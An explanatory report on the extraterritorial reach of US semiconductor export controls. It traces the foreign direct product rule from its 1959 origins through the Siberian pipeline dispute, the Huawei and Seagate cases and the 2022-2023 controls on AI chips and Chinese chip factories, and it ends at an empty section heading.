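# The extraterritorial reach of US semiconductor export controls and the foreign direct product rule

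## How US export law reaches goods made in other countries

Under the foreign direct product rule (FDPR), part of US export law, a foreign company may need a US licence to sell a product it made outside the United States if US technology, software or equipment helped to make it. The rule dates from 1959 and mainly covered military goods and satellites for about sixty years. Since 2020, successive US administrations have used it to stop foreign factories from supplying Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, and then to keep advanced chips away from China more generally. These chips are the powerful processors that companies use mainly to train and run large AI models.

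The foreign direct product rule matters for chips because the industry spreads its work over many countries. Nvidia, for example, designs a processor in California, and a foundry (a company that manufactures chips designed by others) makes it in Taiwan. Other firms in Asia may package and test it, and the buyer can be anywhere. A control that worked only at the American border would not cover a chip shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia or China. The rule covers that shipment and binds the Taiwanese, Korean, Japanese or Dutch company involved, whether or not its own government wants the same restriction.

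### What makes an item "subject to the EAR"

The FDPR belongs to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exports of civilian goods and technology that also have military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. An item within US export jurisdiction is "subject to the EAR", wherever it is and whoever owns it. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the part of the regulations that fixes this jurisdiction, an item can come within it in four main ways:

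- It is in the United States, even if it is only passing through from one foreign country to another.
- It is of US origin, wherever in the world it now is.
- It is foreign-made but contains more than a set share of controlled US content. This is the de minimis rule.
- It is foreign-made and is the "direct product" of specified US technology or software, or of a plant that is itself such a product. This is the FDPR.

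Whether an item subject to the EAR needs a licence depends on what it is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. Many such items need no licence. If an item is outside US jurisdiction, the licensing rules for items do not apply.

Under the de minimis rule, the seller calculates what share of a product's value is controlled US content. For most destinations, the product is outside the EAR if that share is 25% or less. For a few embargoed countries, including Iran and North Korea, the limit is 10%. A German machine worth $1 million that contains $200,000 of controlled US parts is therefore subject to the EAR if it goes to Iran but not if it goes to India.

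BIS has set the limit on US-origin content at zero for some goods. Certain chipmaking machines bound for China become subject to the EAR if they contain a single US-origin chip of a listed kind, unless an exclusion applies. A separate zero limit covers a class of lithography equipment used to make the most advanced chips, but it does not apply if the country that first exported the machine has put such equipment on its own control list. BIS notes that Japan added this equipment to its list in July 2023 and the Netherlands did so in September 2024.

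The de minimis rule covers few finished chips because it counts only the controlled US content inside a product. A processor made in a Taiwanese factory may depend on etching machines from California and design software from Silicon Valley, but it contains neither, and its controlled US content may be close to zero. The FDPR fills this gap by basing jurisdiction on how the product was made.

### Exports, control lists and licences

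Under the EAR, an export is a shipment out of the United States, a reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within one foreign country. The term "reexport" is misleading because shipping a chip directly from a Taiwanese factory to a Chinese buyer counts as a reexport if the FDPR covers the chip, even though the chip has never been in the United States. Routing it through a third country makes no difference, since the regulations go by the final destination. Because the rules also cover in-country transfers, BIS can require a licence when a chip already in a Malaysian warehouse, for example, passes to a new owner.

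BIS lists sensitive items on the Commerce Control List and gives each entry an export control classification number (ECCN). The first character gives the category (3 for electronics, 4 for computers), and the second gives the type of item (A for finished goods, B for production equipment, D for software, E for technology). Advanced chips fall mainly under 3A090, and computers containing them under 4A090. Items subject to the EAR but not on the list are designated EAR99, which covers most ordinary consumer goods.

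The Entity List is a separate list of foreign people and companies that may not receive specified items without a licence. BIS has marked some names with a numbered footnote, which means that a version of the FDPR applies to those parties.

Some transactions qualify for a licence exception, which lets the seller proceed without an individual application as long as certain conditions are met. Otherwise the seller must apply, and the outcome depends heavily on the review policy. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse the application unless the applicant gives them a reason to approve it. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each application without a presumption either way. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) adopted a presumption of approval for advanced chips going to countries outside Macau and Country Group D:5 (the countries under a US arms embargo, including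 China). The rule withheld this presumption from companies that are headquartered in those places or whose ultimate parent is.

### The three questions

The FDPR is a family of rules. As of August 2026, 15 CFR 734.9 contained eleven of them, one with three variants. Whether each one applies depends on what US technology went into a product, what the product is, and where or to whom it is going.

An item can meet the input requirement in two ways. The first is to be the direct product of specified technology or software. BIS's *Section 734.9 Foreign "Direct Product" Rules (FDPR)* (2024), a table setting out the rules then in force, defines a direct product as the immediate result, including processes and services, of using a technology or a piece of software. The second is to be made by a plant, or by a "major component" of a plant, that is itself the direct product of specified US technology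 or software. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. Under the chip rules, that equipment can be made in the US or abroad, as long as the technology behind it was American.

The rules that bear most on chips combine the questions differently:

| Rule | What went in | What came out | Where or to whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | US technology or software sensitive enough to require a written assurance from the recipient | Items on the control list for national security reasons | Countries of national security concern or under embargo |
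| Entity List, footnotes 1 and 4 | Listed electronics, computing and telecoms technology or software | Anything | A transaction involving a footnoted company, or goods for use in its products |
| Advanced computing | A similar list | Advanced chips, computers containing them and related technology | Anywhere in the world |
| Supercomputer | A similar list | Anything | Use in a supercomputer in China or Macau |
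| Chipmaking equipment | Listed chipmaking technology or software, or a chip inside the machine that came from a plant built on it | Specified chipmaking machines | Macau or Country Group D:5 |

The national security rule is the older pattern, and all three questions narrow it. The rule for footnotes 1 and 4 has no limit on products, so it can cover goods of no military interest. Charlynn Teter, in *Out of Control* (2026), a comment in the Chicago Journal of International Law, gives the examples of a Tesla car, a five-year-old Apple laptop and a Sony PlayStation. In Teter's reading, anyone who sold one of these to a footnoted company could breach US law. That reading is slightly too broad. Teter treats footnote 5 as equally unlimited, but the text confines it to listed kinds of chipmaking equipment. And a car falls under footnotes 1 and 4 only if the car itself, or essential equipment in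 the plant that built it, traces back to listed US technology; containing a chip is not enough. Such equipment is so common that cars may often meet this test, but each case has to be checked.

In August 2024, BIS described the advanced computing rule as covering chips bound for particular groups of countries, or for use in equipment going to Chinese-headquartered companies elsewhere. The rule has since become worldwide, and it stayed worldwide when BIS rewrote the chip controls in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026). A Taiwanese-made AI chip sold in Germany is therefore subject to the EAR, although the sale will usually need no licence. Because the chip is already within US jurisdiction, BIS can later require a licence for its resale, or for sales to a newly suspect country, without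 amending the FDPR again.

Every version of the FDPR requires some US input. Without that requirement, there would be no American connection on which to base the claim of jurisdiction, and lawyers already dispute whether the existing connection is enough. The requirement is weakest in the chipmaking equipment rule, where a machine designed and built abroad meets it by containing one chip from a factory that uses equipment derived from listed US technology. Modern machines contain many chips, nearly all from such factories, so the requirement excludes very few machines.

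### Why almost every advanced chip meets the input test

Engineers need specialised software to lay out and check the billions of transistors in a leading-edge chip. The main suppliers of this software, Synopsys and Cadence, are American. Making the chip takes hundreds of steps, in which machines deposit thin films, etch patterns into them, implant atoms and inspect the results. American companies such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA supply equipment for many of these steps, and every leading factory uses some of it.

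One such machine is enough if it is essential to production. The underlying technology doesn't have to be especially sensitive, since the qualifying ECCNs include broad, lightly controlled categories such as 3D991 and 3E991. Teter describes the input test as working on a "contamination" principle, and the description fits chips. A foundry could replace most of its American equipment and the rule could still cover its chips, because an inspection tool counts as much as an etching machine.

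A foreign chipmaker could avoid the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) by removing all its US tools, along with foreign tools based on listed US technology, and by working only on designs made without American software. The rule's reach depends on how a chip was actually made, so a chip from a wholly independent supply chain would fall outside it. No company at the leading edge has such a supply chain today.

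### Measuring a chip

The product question for AI chips turns largely on total processing performance (TPP), the EAR's measure of computing power. The formula is

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length of the operation).

A multiply-accumulate operation is a multiplication followed by an addition. It counts as two operations, hence the 2. Chip makers usually advertise the total of individual operations, in which case the sum is simply that figure times the bit length. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI processor introduced in 2022, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

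1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

At 16 bits the H100 runs at half the speed but gets the same score, since half of 1,979 times 16 is 15,832. Multiplying by bit length stops a manufacturer from lowering the score by quoting performance at another precision. If the scores differ between precisions, the highest one counts. The formula ignores the speed Nvidia also advertises for calculations that skip zeros, which is about twice as high.

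A data-centre chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more falls in the most tightly controlled class of 3A090. The H100's TPP is more than three times that threshold.

### A chip with no American party

Suppose a British company designs an AI processor with a TPP of 12,000. A Taiwanese foundry makes it, and a Chinese internet company orders a thousand for its data centre in China. None of the three has an American owner, and the chips never enter the United States. The parties would have to work through the following:

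1. **Do the ordinary grounds of jurisdiction apply?** No. The chips are not in the United States or of US origin, and we can assume their controlled US content is far below 25%.
2. **Did listed US technology go in?** Yes. The British engineers used American design software, and the foundry used American etching machines. Either would do.
3. **Is the chip a covered product?** Yes, since 12,000 is well above 4,800. The foundry cannot simply accept a customer's assurance that a chip is harmless, because BIS requires it to presume that certain advanced logic chips are data-centre processors of the controlled class.
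4. **Is the destination covered?** Yes, as every destination is. The chips are now subject to the EAR.
5. **Does this sale need a licence?** Yes, because China is in Country Group D:5. The exceptions for weaker or consumer chips would not help with a data-centre processor this powerful.
6. **How will BIS review the application?** With a presumption of denial, because the shipment from Taiwan is a reexport.

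The last answer would change if the seller shipped the chips through the United States. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200, its equivalents and weaker chips to case-by-case review for China and Macau. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the change applies only to US exports of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. If the British chip also met the bandwidth limit, the seller could bring it into the United States and apply to export it from there. The chip would still have to be commercially available in the United States, and the exporter would have to supply extensive certifications.

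The answer at step 5 depends on the buyer. A sale to a German university would ordinarily need no licence, but a sale to the German subsidiary of a Chinese company would. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) makes explicit that the requirement depends on where the company is headquartered, even when the buyer is elsewhere. A sale to a Malaysian company would also need a licence, since the November 2026 rule extended the requirement to Malaysia and four other countries. If the chip were too weak for 3A090, the advanced computing rule would not apply, but a sale to a company with footnote 4 beside its name would still need a licence.

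Whether these rules apply often depends on facts that a seller may not have. A distributor in Singapore cannot easily find out which machines a foundry used or who owns a customer's parent company. Several of the rules apply only where the seller has "knowledge" of the destination or the buyer, but the EAR defines knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, so choosing not to ask is no defence. BIS offers a model certificate in which a supplier states that its product would be subject to the EAR if it went to certain places or parties. The certificate is voluntary and does not replace the seller's own checks. BIS can also settle the question by notifying a company individually that particular foreign-made goods are subject to the EAR and need a licence.

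### What happens to a foreign company that disobeys

Compute Law Blog, a newsletter on chip regulation, puts the maximum civil fine at $374,474 per violation, but the 2018 Act allows a fine of twice the value of the transaction if that is more. Fines can add up over many shipments. Seagate, the disk-drive maker, agreed in 2023 to pay $300 million over sales to Huawei. Wilful violations are crimes punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

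Seagate had large operations in the United States. A company with no American assets is harder to investigate and to collect penalties from. BIS may check shipments and gather information abroad, but its regulations direct it to respect the host country's laws as far as possible. Obeying foreign law does not excuse a breach of the EAR, even when a company's home government forbids it to comply.

The stronger measure against such a company is to cut off its supplies. BIS can issue a denial order, which bars the named party, foreign or American, from dealing in items subject to the EAR. It can also put the company on the Entity List. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November 2026 rule, foreign persons involved in evasion risk Entity listing and temporary export prohibitions. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and new licence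 requirements.

A broad cutoff of this kind would damage a foundry far more than a fine. The foundry needs spare parts, chemicals, servicing and software updates from American suppliers, which would have to stop supplying it or seek licences. Non-American suppliers would face the same choice wherever the FDPR or the de minimis rule covers their goods. Equipment the foundry already owns is only a partial safeguard, because under the EAR a software key that renews permission to use a program or machine needs the same authorisation as the program or machine itself. If BIS lists a company after it has bought software, the next renewal key can require a BIS licence that the original purchase did not.

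Suppliers carry out the penalty to avoid the same treatment themselves, so no foreign court or police force is needed. That probably explains most of the compliance by foreign chipmakers. The threat is much weaker against a company that has already lost its American suppliers or never depended on them.

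## From the Cold War to Huawei, 1959 to early 2022

The foreign direct product rule began in 1959 as part of the Cold War embargo on the Soviet bloc. The US government could stop an American company from selling a sensitive machine to Moscow, but a West German company with a licence to the American design could build the same machine and sell it there. US officials first dealt with this problem through contracts. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), foreign buyers and licensees of American technology had to promise from the early 1950s to follow US rules when they resold the technology or sold products they had made with it. The 1959 rule put those products directly under US control.

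The rule stayed narrow for decades. BIS's *Foreign Direct Products of U.S. Technology* (2010) still limited it to goods under national security controls that were going to a country of national security concern or a state supporter of terrorism. *The Extraterritorial Reach of US Export Control Law* (Voetelink, 2023) describes how the US government moved some satellites and munitions from its arms regulations to the EAR from 2013 onwards, after which BIS added versions of the rule for foreign products made with that technology. Allies had little reason to object, because most already restricted similar goods under their own laws, and during the Cold War they coordinated their lists with Washington through a committee called CoCom.

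### The Siberian gas pipeline

The Reagan administration broke this pattern in 1982 by applying the same idea to civilian goods that its allies wanted to sell. After Poland's government imposed martial law in December 1981, Reagan held Moscow responsible and embargoed American equipment for a 3,500-mile pipeline that was to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. European companies were building the pipeline's turbines around American rotors, under licence from General Electric. *Taking Peacetime Trade Sanctions to the Limit* (Perlow, 1983) explains that the embargo had a gap because John Brown in Britain and Nuovo Pignone in Italy already had some of the rotors, and Alsthom-Atlantique in France had a licence to make more.

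In June 1982 the Commerce Department closed the gap by requiring US permission for three kinds of sale to the Soviet Union:

- Oil and gas equipment from a foreign subsidiary of an American company, even if it contained no American parts or technology.
- Oil and gas equipment of US origin, whoever was reselling it.
- Foreign-made products of American technical data on such equipment, if the data had left the United States under a written assurance, if an American company had licensed the data or received royalties for it, or if the foreign company had agreed to obey US export rules.

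The order applied even to contracts that companies had signed before the embargo began. The Commerce Department estimated that it affected about thirteen licensees and seven subsidiaries. One of them, the West German turbine maker AEG-Kanis, stood to lose a contract worth 650 million marks, which supported more than 1,000 jobs.

In August the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, sent Washington a formal protest. The Community's written *Comments on the U.S. Regulations* (1982) called the order unlawful because it regulated what European companies did in Europe, and because "goods and technology do not have any nationality" that could extend American jurisdiction abroad. The Community also objected that Washington was enlisting European companies even though US law contained measures against foreign boycotts that tried to enlist American ones. It pointed out that the United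 States had let sellers honour existing contracts when it stopped grain shipments to the Soviet Union after the invasion of Afghanistan.

The Europeans also raised practical objections. They argued that the embargo might not delay the gas, because Soviet pipelines had enough spare capacity for the early deliveries, and that companies everywhere would start to doubt American suppliers. Siberian gas would supply less than 4% of the Community's energy even at its peak, according to the European Community's *Gas Pipeline Embargo* (1982).

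Supporters of the embargo answered that the European companies had agreed to follow US export rules. *Resisting Pipeline Pressures*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American research institute, pointed to technology-transfer clauses in the companies' contracts with US suppliers and urged prosecution of any company that ignored them. The Community replied that a private contract cannot extend a government's jurisdiction, and that Washington was promoting such clauses to get round the limits of its jurisdiction. The consent argument has some force against a licensee that signed such a clause, but not against a subsidiary selling equipment of European design or a company that paid royalties without promising to follow US export rules.

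European governments also acted. On 30 June, Britain made an order under the Protection of Trading Interests Act, which lets ministers forbid British companies to comply with foreign trade measures. Peter Rees, the trade minister, told Parliament that the government would not hesitate to use the Act's further powers, according to Hansard (1982), the record of parliamentary debates. Rees had also raised America's continuing grain sales to Moscow with the US commerce secretary.

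France went further and requisitioned the services of Dresser-France, a Dallas company's subsidiary, to make it finish and deliver its compressors. On 26 August the compressors went aboard a Soviet-bound ship under police supervision. That afternoon the Commerce Department barred Dresser-France from any transaction involving American exports. Penalties against other companies followed. The commerce secretary estimated that the penalties would cost four European companies between $75 million and $600 million each over three years, and American companies about $600 million. Reagan soon limited the penalties to oil and gas equipment. Perlow writes that officials feared a wider ban would severely damage John Brown, which was already in financial trouble, and embarrass Margaret Thatcher, one of Reagan's closest allies.

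A Dutch court considered the order in a private lawsuit, *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV*, decided on 17 September 1982. Sensor, a Dutch company with an American parent, had agreed to supply a French buyer with geophones, instruments used in seismic surveys, for delivery to the Soviet Union, but then refused to deliver them because of the embargo. The court found that the order could not be justified by Sensor's American ownership, US security interests or effects inside the United States, and required Sensor to deliver.

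Reagan lifted the sanctions on 13 November, less than five months after extending them. In a radio address published by the Reagan Library (1982), he said the allies had agreed to sign no new contracts for Soviet gas while they studied alternatives, to strengthen their controls on strategic goods and to harmonise their export credit policies. In an exchange that the library also published, reporters asked whether he had "caved in to the Europeans", and he denied it. Three hours after the address, France declared that it was "not a party" to the agreement.

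Perlow thinks Reagan needed a visible concession to save face, whereas France had always held that the sanctions were illegal and should be lifted whatever else the allies agreed. In a letter to Thatcher the day before, published by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation, Reagan himself called the decision on sanctions "separate". Even if there was no formal exchange, the outcome looked like one, since Washington gave up its claim over the allies' companies and most of the allies promised tighter controls of their own.

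### The Export Control Reform Act of 2018

The pipeline order relied on a section of the Export Administration Act of 1979 that allowed foreign policy controls. The Act had a separate section for national security controls, and the Community, in arguing against the order, pointed out that the administration had not claimed a threat to American security.

Congress let the 1979 Act lapse in 2001, and for the next seventeen years presidents kept the EAR in force by renewing a declaration of national emergency. The Export Control Reform Act, which President Trump signed on 13 August 2018 as part of the annual defence bill, ended this arrangement. It repealed almost all of the 1979 Act and kept the existing regulations in force, as BIS later explained in its *Order Relating to Seagate Technology LLC and Seagate Singapore International Headquarters*, a penalty case about disk drives.

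The 2018 Act has no expiry date. It directs the president to control exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", whether the seller is American or foreign. It leaves BIS to decide by regulation when a foreign-made product meets that description, so BIS can issue a new foreign direct product rule without going back to Congress. It did so within two years of the Act's passage.

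### Huawei's chips

BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, citing an indictment that accused the company of conspiring with an Iranian affiliate to obstruct the US Treasury's sanctions office. The listing blocked sales only of items already subject to the EAR, which Huawei's most important chips were not. Its subsidiary HiSilicon designed them in China, and TSMC, the world's largest foundry, made them in Taiwan with too little controlled US content to exceed the de minimis threshold. TSMC kept supplying Huawei, which provided about 14% of its revenue in 2019.

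In May 2020 BIS wrote a rule to cover those chips. It applied the EAR to certain items, such as chip designs, that Huawei produced or developed with listed US technology or software. It also covered chips that a foundry made from Huawei's designs on equipment derived from listed US technology. HiSilicon used American design software and TSMC used American machines, so the processors in Huawei's phones were now subject to the EAR. Foundries could finish chips already in production if they shipped them by mid-September. TSMC took no new orders from Huawei and stopped shipping to the company by the deadline.

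Huawei could still buy chips that other companies had designed. The May rule did not cover a standard phone processor from MediaTek, a Taiwanese company, even if TSMC had made it on the same machines as Huawei's own chips. Companies pointed out such routes in comments to BIS, which accepted that they were unfair to sellers whose comparable products needed a licence.

On 17 August 2020 the Commerce Department dropped the requirement that an item be based on a Huawei design. A seller now needed a licence if it knew that a covered item would go into Huawei's products or be used to make them, or that Huawei was a party to the deal in any role. This version of the rule still applies to companies marked with footnote 1 on the Entity List.

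Suppliers in several countries complied within weeks. The Seagate order mentions the European chipmaker STMicroelectronics, which stopped shipping on 15 September, and SK Hynix of South Korea, which asked BIS for a licence. Japanese chipmakers looked for other customers. BIS did license some sales of older technology, including Qualcomm's processors for 4G phones, but TSMC could no longer make Huawei's advanced designs. Huawei drew on its stockpile and in November 2020 sold its Honor phone brand. Its revenue fell by almost 29% in 2021.

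France had ordered Dresser-France to supply Moscow, but no government ordered its companies to keep supplying Huawei. Britain banned Huawei equipment from its 5G networks in July 2020, partly because the May rule had made Huawei's chip supply unreliable. Complying also cost companies less than it had cost the turbine makers. TSMC had other customers waiting for its most advanced production lines, and its revenue rose in 2020 despite the loss of Huawei.

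### Seagate's disk drives

Seagate makes hard disk drives, ordinary storage devices for computers and data centres. It is run from California, but most of its plants were in Asia and Northern Ireland. Between August 2020 and September 2021 it supplied about 7.4 million drives, worth $1.1 billion, to Huawei or in deals involving Huawei, all without a licence. BIS's case that these drives were subject to the EAR went as follows:

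1. **The equipment.** Seagate's plants used a laser inspection system to look for pits, bumps and particles on the disks. The system was the direct product of US technology classified under 3E991, which the August rule listed.
2. **Its role in the plant.** BIS counts listed equipment as essential if it plays a part in any stage of production. The inspection system was therefore a "major component" of the plants, although it contributed no part or material to the finished drives.
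3. **The product.** The August rule had no limit on products, so it did not matter that the drives were ordinary commercial goods.
4. **The buyer.** Huawei was a party to the transactions, so each one needed a licence.

Etching and deposition machines from another supplier led to the same result. Seagate had looked only at the last stage of its manufacturing process, whereas the rule covered every stage. In January 2021 the supplier of the etching machines warned Seagate in writing that its equipment could trigger the licence requirement, but Seagate kept shipping.

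Western Digital and Toshiba, the only other makers of hard drives, had stopped selling to Huawei, and Seagate gained as a result. Its drive sales to Huawei grew from less than $400 million in 2019 to more than $600 million in 2020. A control of this kind works only if every capable supplier obeys, since the last one left can take the whole market. This vulnerability probably helps explain the size of the penalty.

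In October 2022, Seagate still maintained that the drives were outside the rules, according to a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post. It settled in April 2023 and admitted the conduct. BIS's *BIS Imposes $300 Million Penalty Against Seagate Technology LLC* (2023) called the fine the largest of its kind in the agency's history and more than twice Seagate's estimated profit from the sales. BIS also imposed a five-year denial order but suspended it. Because Seagate settled, no court had to decide whether BIS was right to treat an inspection machine as essential to production.

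### Russia and the exemption for partners

When Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, BIS responded with two more foreign direct product rules, which it extended to Belarus a week later. One covered a wide range of foreign-made goods going to anyone in Russia. The other covered nearly anything going to military buyers that BIS had marked with footnote 3 on the Entity List.

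This time BIS exempted partner countries from the start. The new rules did not require a US licence to ship foreign-made goods from 32 countries that had adopted similar controls or said they would: the 27 members of the European Union, Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and New Zealand. A German company that wanted to sell German-made electronics to Russia had to satisfy the German authorities instead of BIS, but it still needed US permission to resell goods of American origin.

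South Korea was not on the first list of exempt countries. Its government had been slower to commit to sanctions, and its exporters now faced US licence requirements on goods they made at home. Seoul announced matching export controls within days, and Washington added South Korea to the list in early March. Korean officials had openly sought the exemption for their exporters, though they also had other reasons to join the sanctions.

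The exemption became the model for later bargaining because it deals with the main problem of 1982, when European companies faced conflicting orders from two governments. A company in an exempt country answers to its own government for the goods it makes, and that government's customs officers and courts can enforce the control far more easily than BIS can from abroad. The threat of the US rule also gives other governments a reason to restrict the trade themselves, since otherwise their exporters would have to apply to Washington.

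Cooperation against Russia was easy to get because most of the exempt governments already wanted to punish Moscow and gave up little by matching the American controls. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea had much more to lose in China, a major market for their chips and chipmaking machines, and faced no emergency there comparable to Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

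## Controls on AI chips and foreign chip factories, October 2022 to 2023

On 7 October 2022 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to AI chips, without waiting for US allies to agree. The new rule covered any Chinese buyer of a sufficiently powerful chip, whereas the Huawei rules had covered only one company and its affiliates. It also restricted supplies to chip factories in China, including those owned by Korean and Taiwanese companies.

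BIS gave mainly military reasons for the controls. Advanced chips and supercomputers help design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military planning and support mass surveillance. China's policy of "military-civil fusion" also makes it hard to tell a civilian buyer from a military one. The aim of US policy had also changed. In September, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States should keep the largest lead it could.

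BIS took public comments only after the rule was in force. Companies complained about the lack of warning, and BIS replied a year later that six months' notice would have given Chinese buyers time to stock up on chipmaking equipment and supercomputer parts.

### AI chips and Chinese chip designs

The advanced computing foreign direct product rule applied from 21 October 2022. Its input test listed nineteen categories of electronics, computing, telecoms and encryption technology and software. The rule covered advanced chips, computers containing them and related technology.

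The destination test was narrower than today's worldwide version. It was met only if the seller knew that the item was going to China, or that it would go into a computer or other controlled equipment bound for China. A Taiwanese chip shipped to a Malaysian server factory was subject to the EAR if the seller knew that the servers were for a Chinese customer.

A chip counted as advanced if it scored at least 4,800 on the measure of computing power that BIS later named total processing performance (TPP) and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. BIS included the speed threshold because companies train large AI models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. Nvidia's A100, then widely used for training, scored 4,992 and exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

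The October rule also covered technology leaving China. If a Shanghai company designed an AI chip with American software, the production files were subject to the EAR, and the company needed a US licence to send them to a foundry in Taiwan. BIS justified this by citing earlier cases in which Chinese-designed chips had been diverted to the Chinese military. It advised foundries to confirm that the designer had a licence, because the EAR forbid anyone to work with technology that has left a country in breach of the regulations.

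This requirement applied to technology developed by "an entity headquartered in" China, an early use of the headquarters test. Foundries became cautious about Chinese designs near the thresholds. According to press reports that October, TSMC suspended production for Biren, a Shanghai designer of AI processors, while it determined whether Biren's chips were covered.

### Supercomputers and listed organisations

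The supercomputer FDPR had the same kind of input test but covered any type of foreign-made item, provided the seller knew it would be used to build, run or repair a supercomputer in China, or to make parts for one. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system capable of 100 petaflops at double precision or 200 at single precision, within a space of 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). One petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second. At the double-precision speed Nvidia advertises for the H100, about 1,500 of these chips would reach the 100-petaflop threshold. The volume limit excludes distant computers connected over the internet.

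The licence requirement was narrower than the claim of jurisdiction because it applied only to listed classes of chips, computers and components. These classes still included ordinary commercial processors. One company objected that a standard laptop could need a licence if someone used it in a supercomputer. Another pointed out that a Chinese data centre might be below the threshold when it bought equipment and later grow past it unnoticed. BIS kept the definition. It said that sellers should assess the information they receive in the normal course of business and need not obtain a statement from every computer user in China. It also promised to add more supercomputer operators to the Entity List.

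Footnote 4 avoided some of this uncertainty by naming the buyers. BIS attached it to 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including the National University of Defense Technology, several national supercomputing centres, the surveillance companies Dahua and Megvii, and the chip designer Phytium. Until then, their suppliers had needed licences only for items already subject to the EAR. The footnote extended the requirement to any foreign-made goods that met the input test, on much the same terms as footnote 1 did for Huawei. BIS explained that many supercomputer parts based on US technology were made outside the United States, so ordinary export controls could not stop them.

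Footnote 4 can apply even when the listed company plays no part in a sale. One commenter asked about a third party that buys components from a listed company, adds a foreign-made part and sells the result to someone else. BIS answered that the foreign-made part still needs a licence, because adding it continues the listed company's "production". On that reading, a Korean component maker may have to ask where its customer's other components came from.

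A separate rule issued on the same day made it easier for BIS to add foreign firms to the Entity List if their home governments did not cooperate with American efforts to promote secure trade, according to Paul Hastings' *New U.S. Semiconductor Technology Controls Impose Strict Burdens*. The rule applied to any country, but the immediate concern was China, where officials had delayed or prevented visits to check how buyers were using American goods.

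### The ban on support by US persons

BIS also restricted what "US persons" could do with items that had no US input, or too little to make them subject to the EAR. The EAR's definition of US persons includes citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organised under US law and anyone in the United States.

From 12 October 2022 US persons needed a licence to ship, help to ship or service items *not* subject to the EAR if they knew that the items would be used to develop or make chips at a Chinese factory producing any of the following:

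- Logic chips (processors) with non-planar transistors, or made at the 16/14-nanometre level or below. Smaller figures mean a more advanced process.
- NAND memory, used for storage, with 128 layers or more.
- DRAM, the working memory of computers, at 18 nanometres or below.

US persons who did not know how advanced a Chinese chip factory was still needed a licence to supply or service chipmaking equipment, materials, software or technology there. For a short list of especially sensitive equipment, US persons needed a licence whatever the factory made.

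The legal basis was a power in the 2018 Act to control Americans' support for nuclear weapons, missiles and certain other military activities. BIS argued that advanced chips could contribute to such programmes and that an individual engineer could not tell which chips would. One commenter asked why someone who knew of no weapons use should need a licence on the theory that their work "could involve" one. BIS replied that China's use of chips in weapons programmes justified a greater duty to find out.

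The rule affected foreign companies immediately. ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the market for lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, told its American staff to stop serving customers in China until it had studied the rule. Chinese toolmakers had American citizens among their founders and senior executives, who now had to give up their work, renounce their citizenship or apply to BIS for a license.

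Companies warned BIS that many foreign employers don't record who is a US person and that the rule might discourage them from hiring Americans. BIS answered that the restriction bound a foreign employer only if it knew that an employee was a US person and was violating the rule. In October 2023 BIS limited the control to people who authorise shipments, carry them out or service equipment, and exempted clerical work. The companion rule on equipment also exempted Americans employed by companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries, unless Chinese owners held a majority stake. American engineers at ASML, for example, could therefore resume work they could not do for a Chinese rival.

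### Korean and Taiwanese factories in China

BIS also required a licence for any item subject to the EAR, including spare parts, if the supplier knew it would be used to develop or produce chips at a Chinese factory above one of the three technology limits. The rule affected some of the world's largest memory plants. Samsung made about 40% of its NAND memory in Xi'an, and SK Hynix made a similar share of its DRAM in Wuxi. TSMC's factory in Nanjing made 16-nanometre logic chips. All three companies needed American machines, parts and servicing to keep their plants running.

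BIS set a presumption of denial for Chinese-owned factories but promised case-by-case review for plants whose owners were headquartered in the United States or certain friendly countries, including South Korea and Taiwan. Within days it gave Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC one-year authorisations to keep supplying their Chinese factories. It also issued a temporary general licence, valid until April 2023, that let companies from outside China and other countries of concern continue to assemble and test advanced chips in China for customers elsewhere.

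South Korea's trade ministry expected little immediate disruption, but a one-year permit was awkward for factories that companies plan and upgrade over many years. SK Hynix told investors in October 2022 that, in an extreme case, it might have to sell its Wuxi plant or move the equipment to Korea. In February 2023 Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, said the United States would probably cap the level of technology that Korean companies could reach in China. The South Korean government was also negotiating over conditions on American chip subsidies that limited recipients' expansion in China. It objected to the uncertainty and asked for more room to expand.

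In October 2023, BIS gave the Korean government most of what it wanted by widening the validated end user (VEU) status that Samsung and SK Hynix already had in China. Their factories there could now receive approved equipment without individual licences, and the status had no expiry date. Choi Sang-mok, the president's senior economic secretary, said this had greatly reduced the uncertainty over Korean operations and investment in China. BIS could still withdraw the status, and did so in 2025.

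Taiwan's government objected less in public. Its economy ministry said in October 2022 that Taiwanese chipmakers would obey Taiwan's laws and help foreign customers meet their own countries' requirements. The government's main practical concern was to keep TSMC's Nanjing factory operating normally. TSMC had less at stake there than the Korean companies did in their memory plants, since its most advanced production was in Taiwan. BIS extended TSMC's temporary authorisation in 2023 and gave the Nanjing plant VEU status in May 2024.

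### How the Netherlands and Japan came to adopt controls

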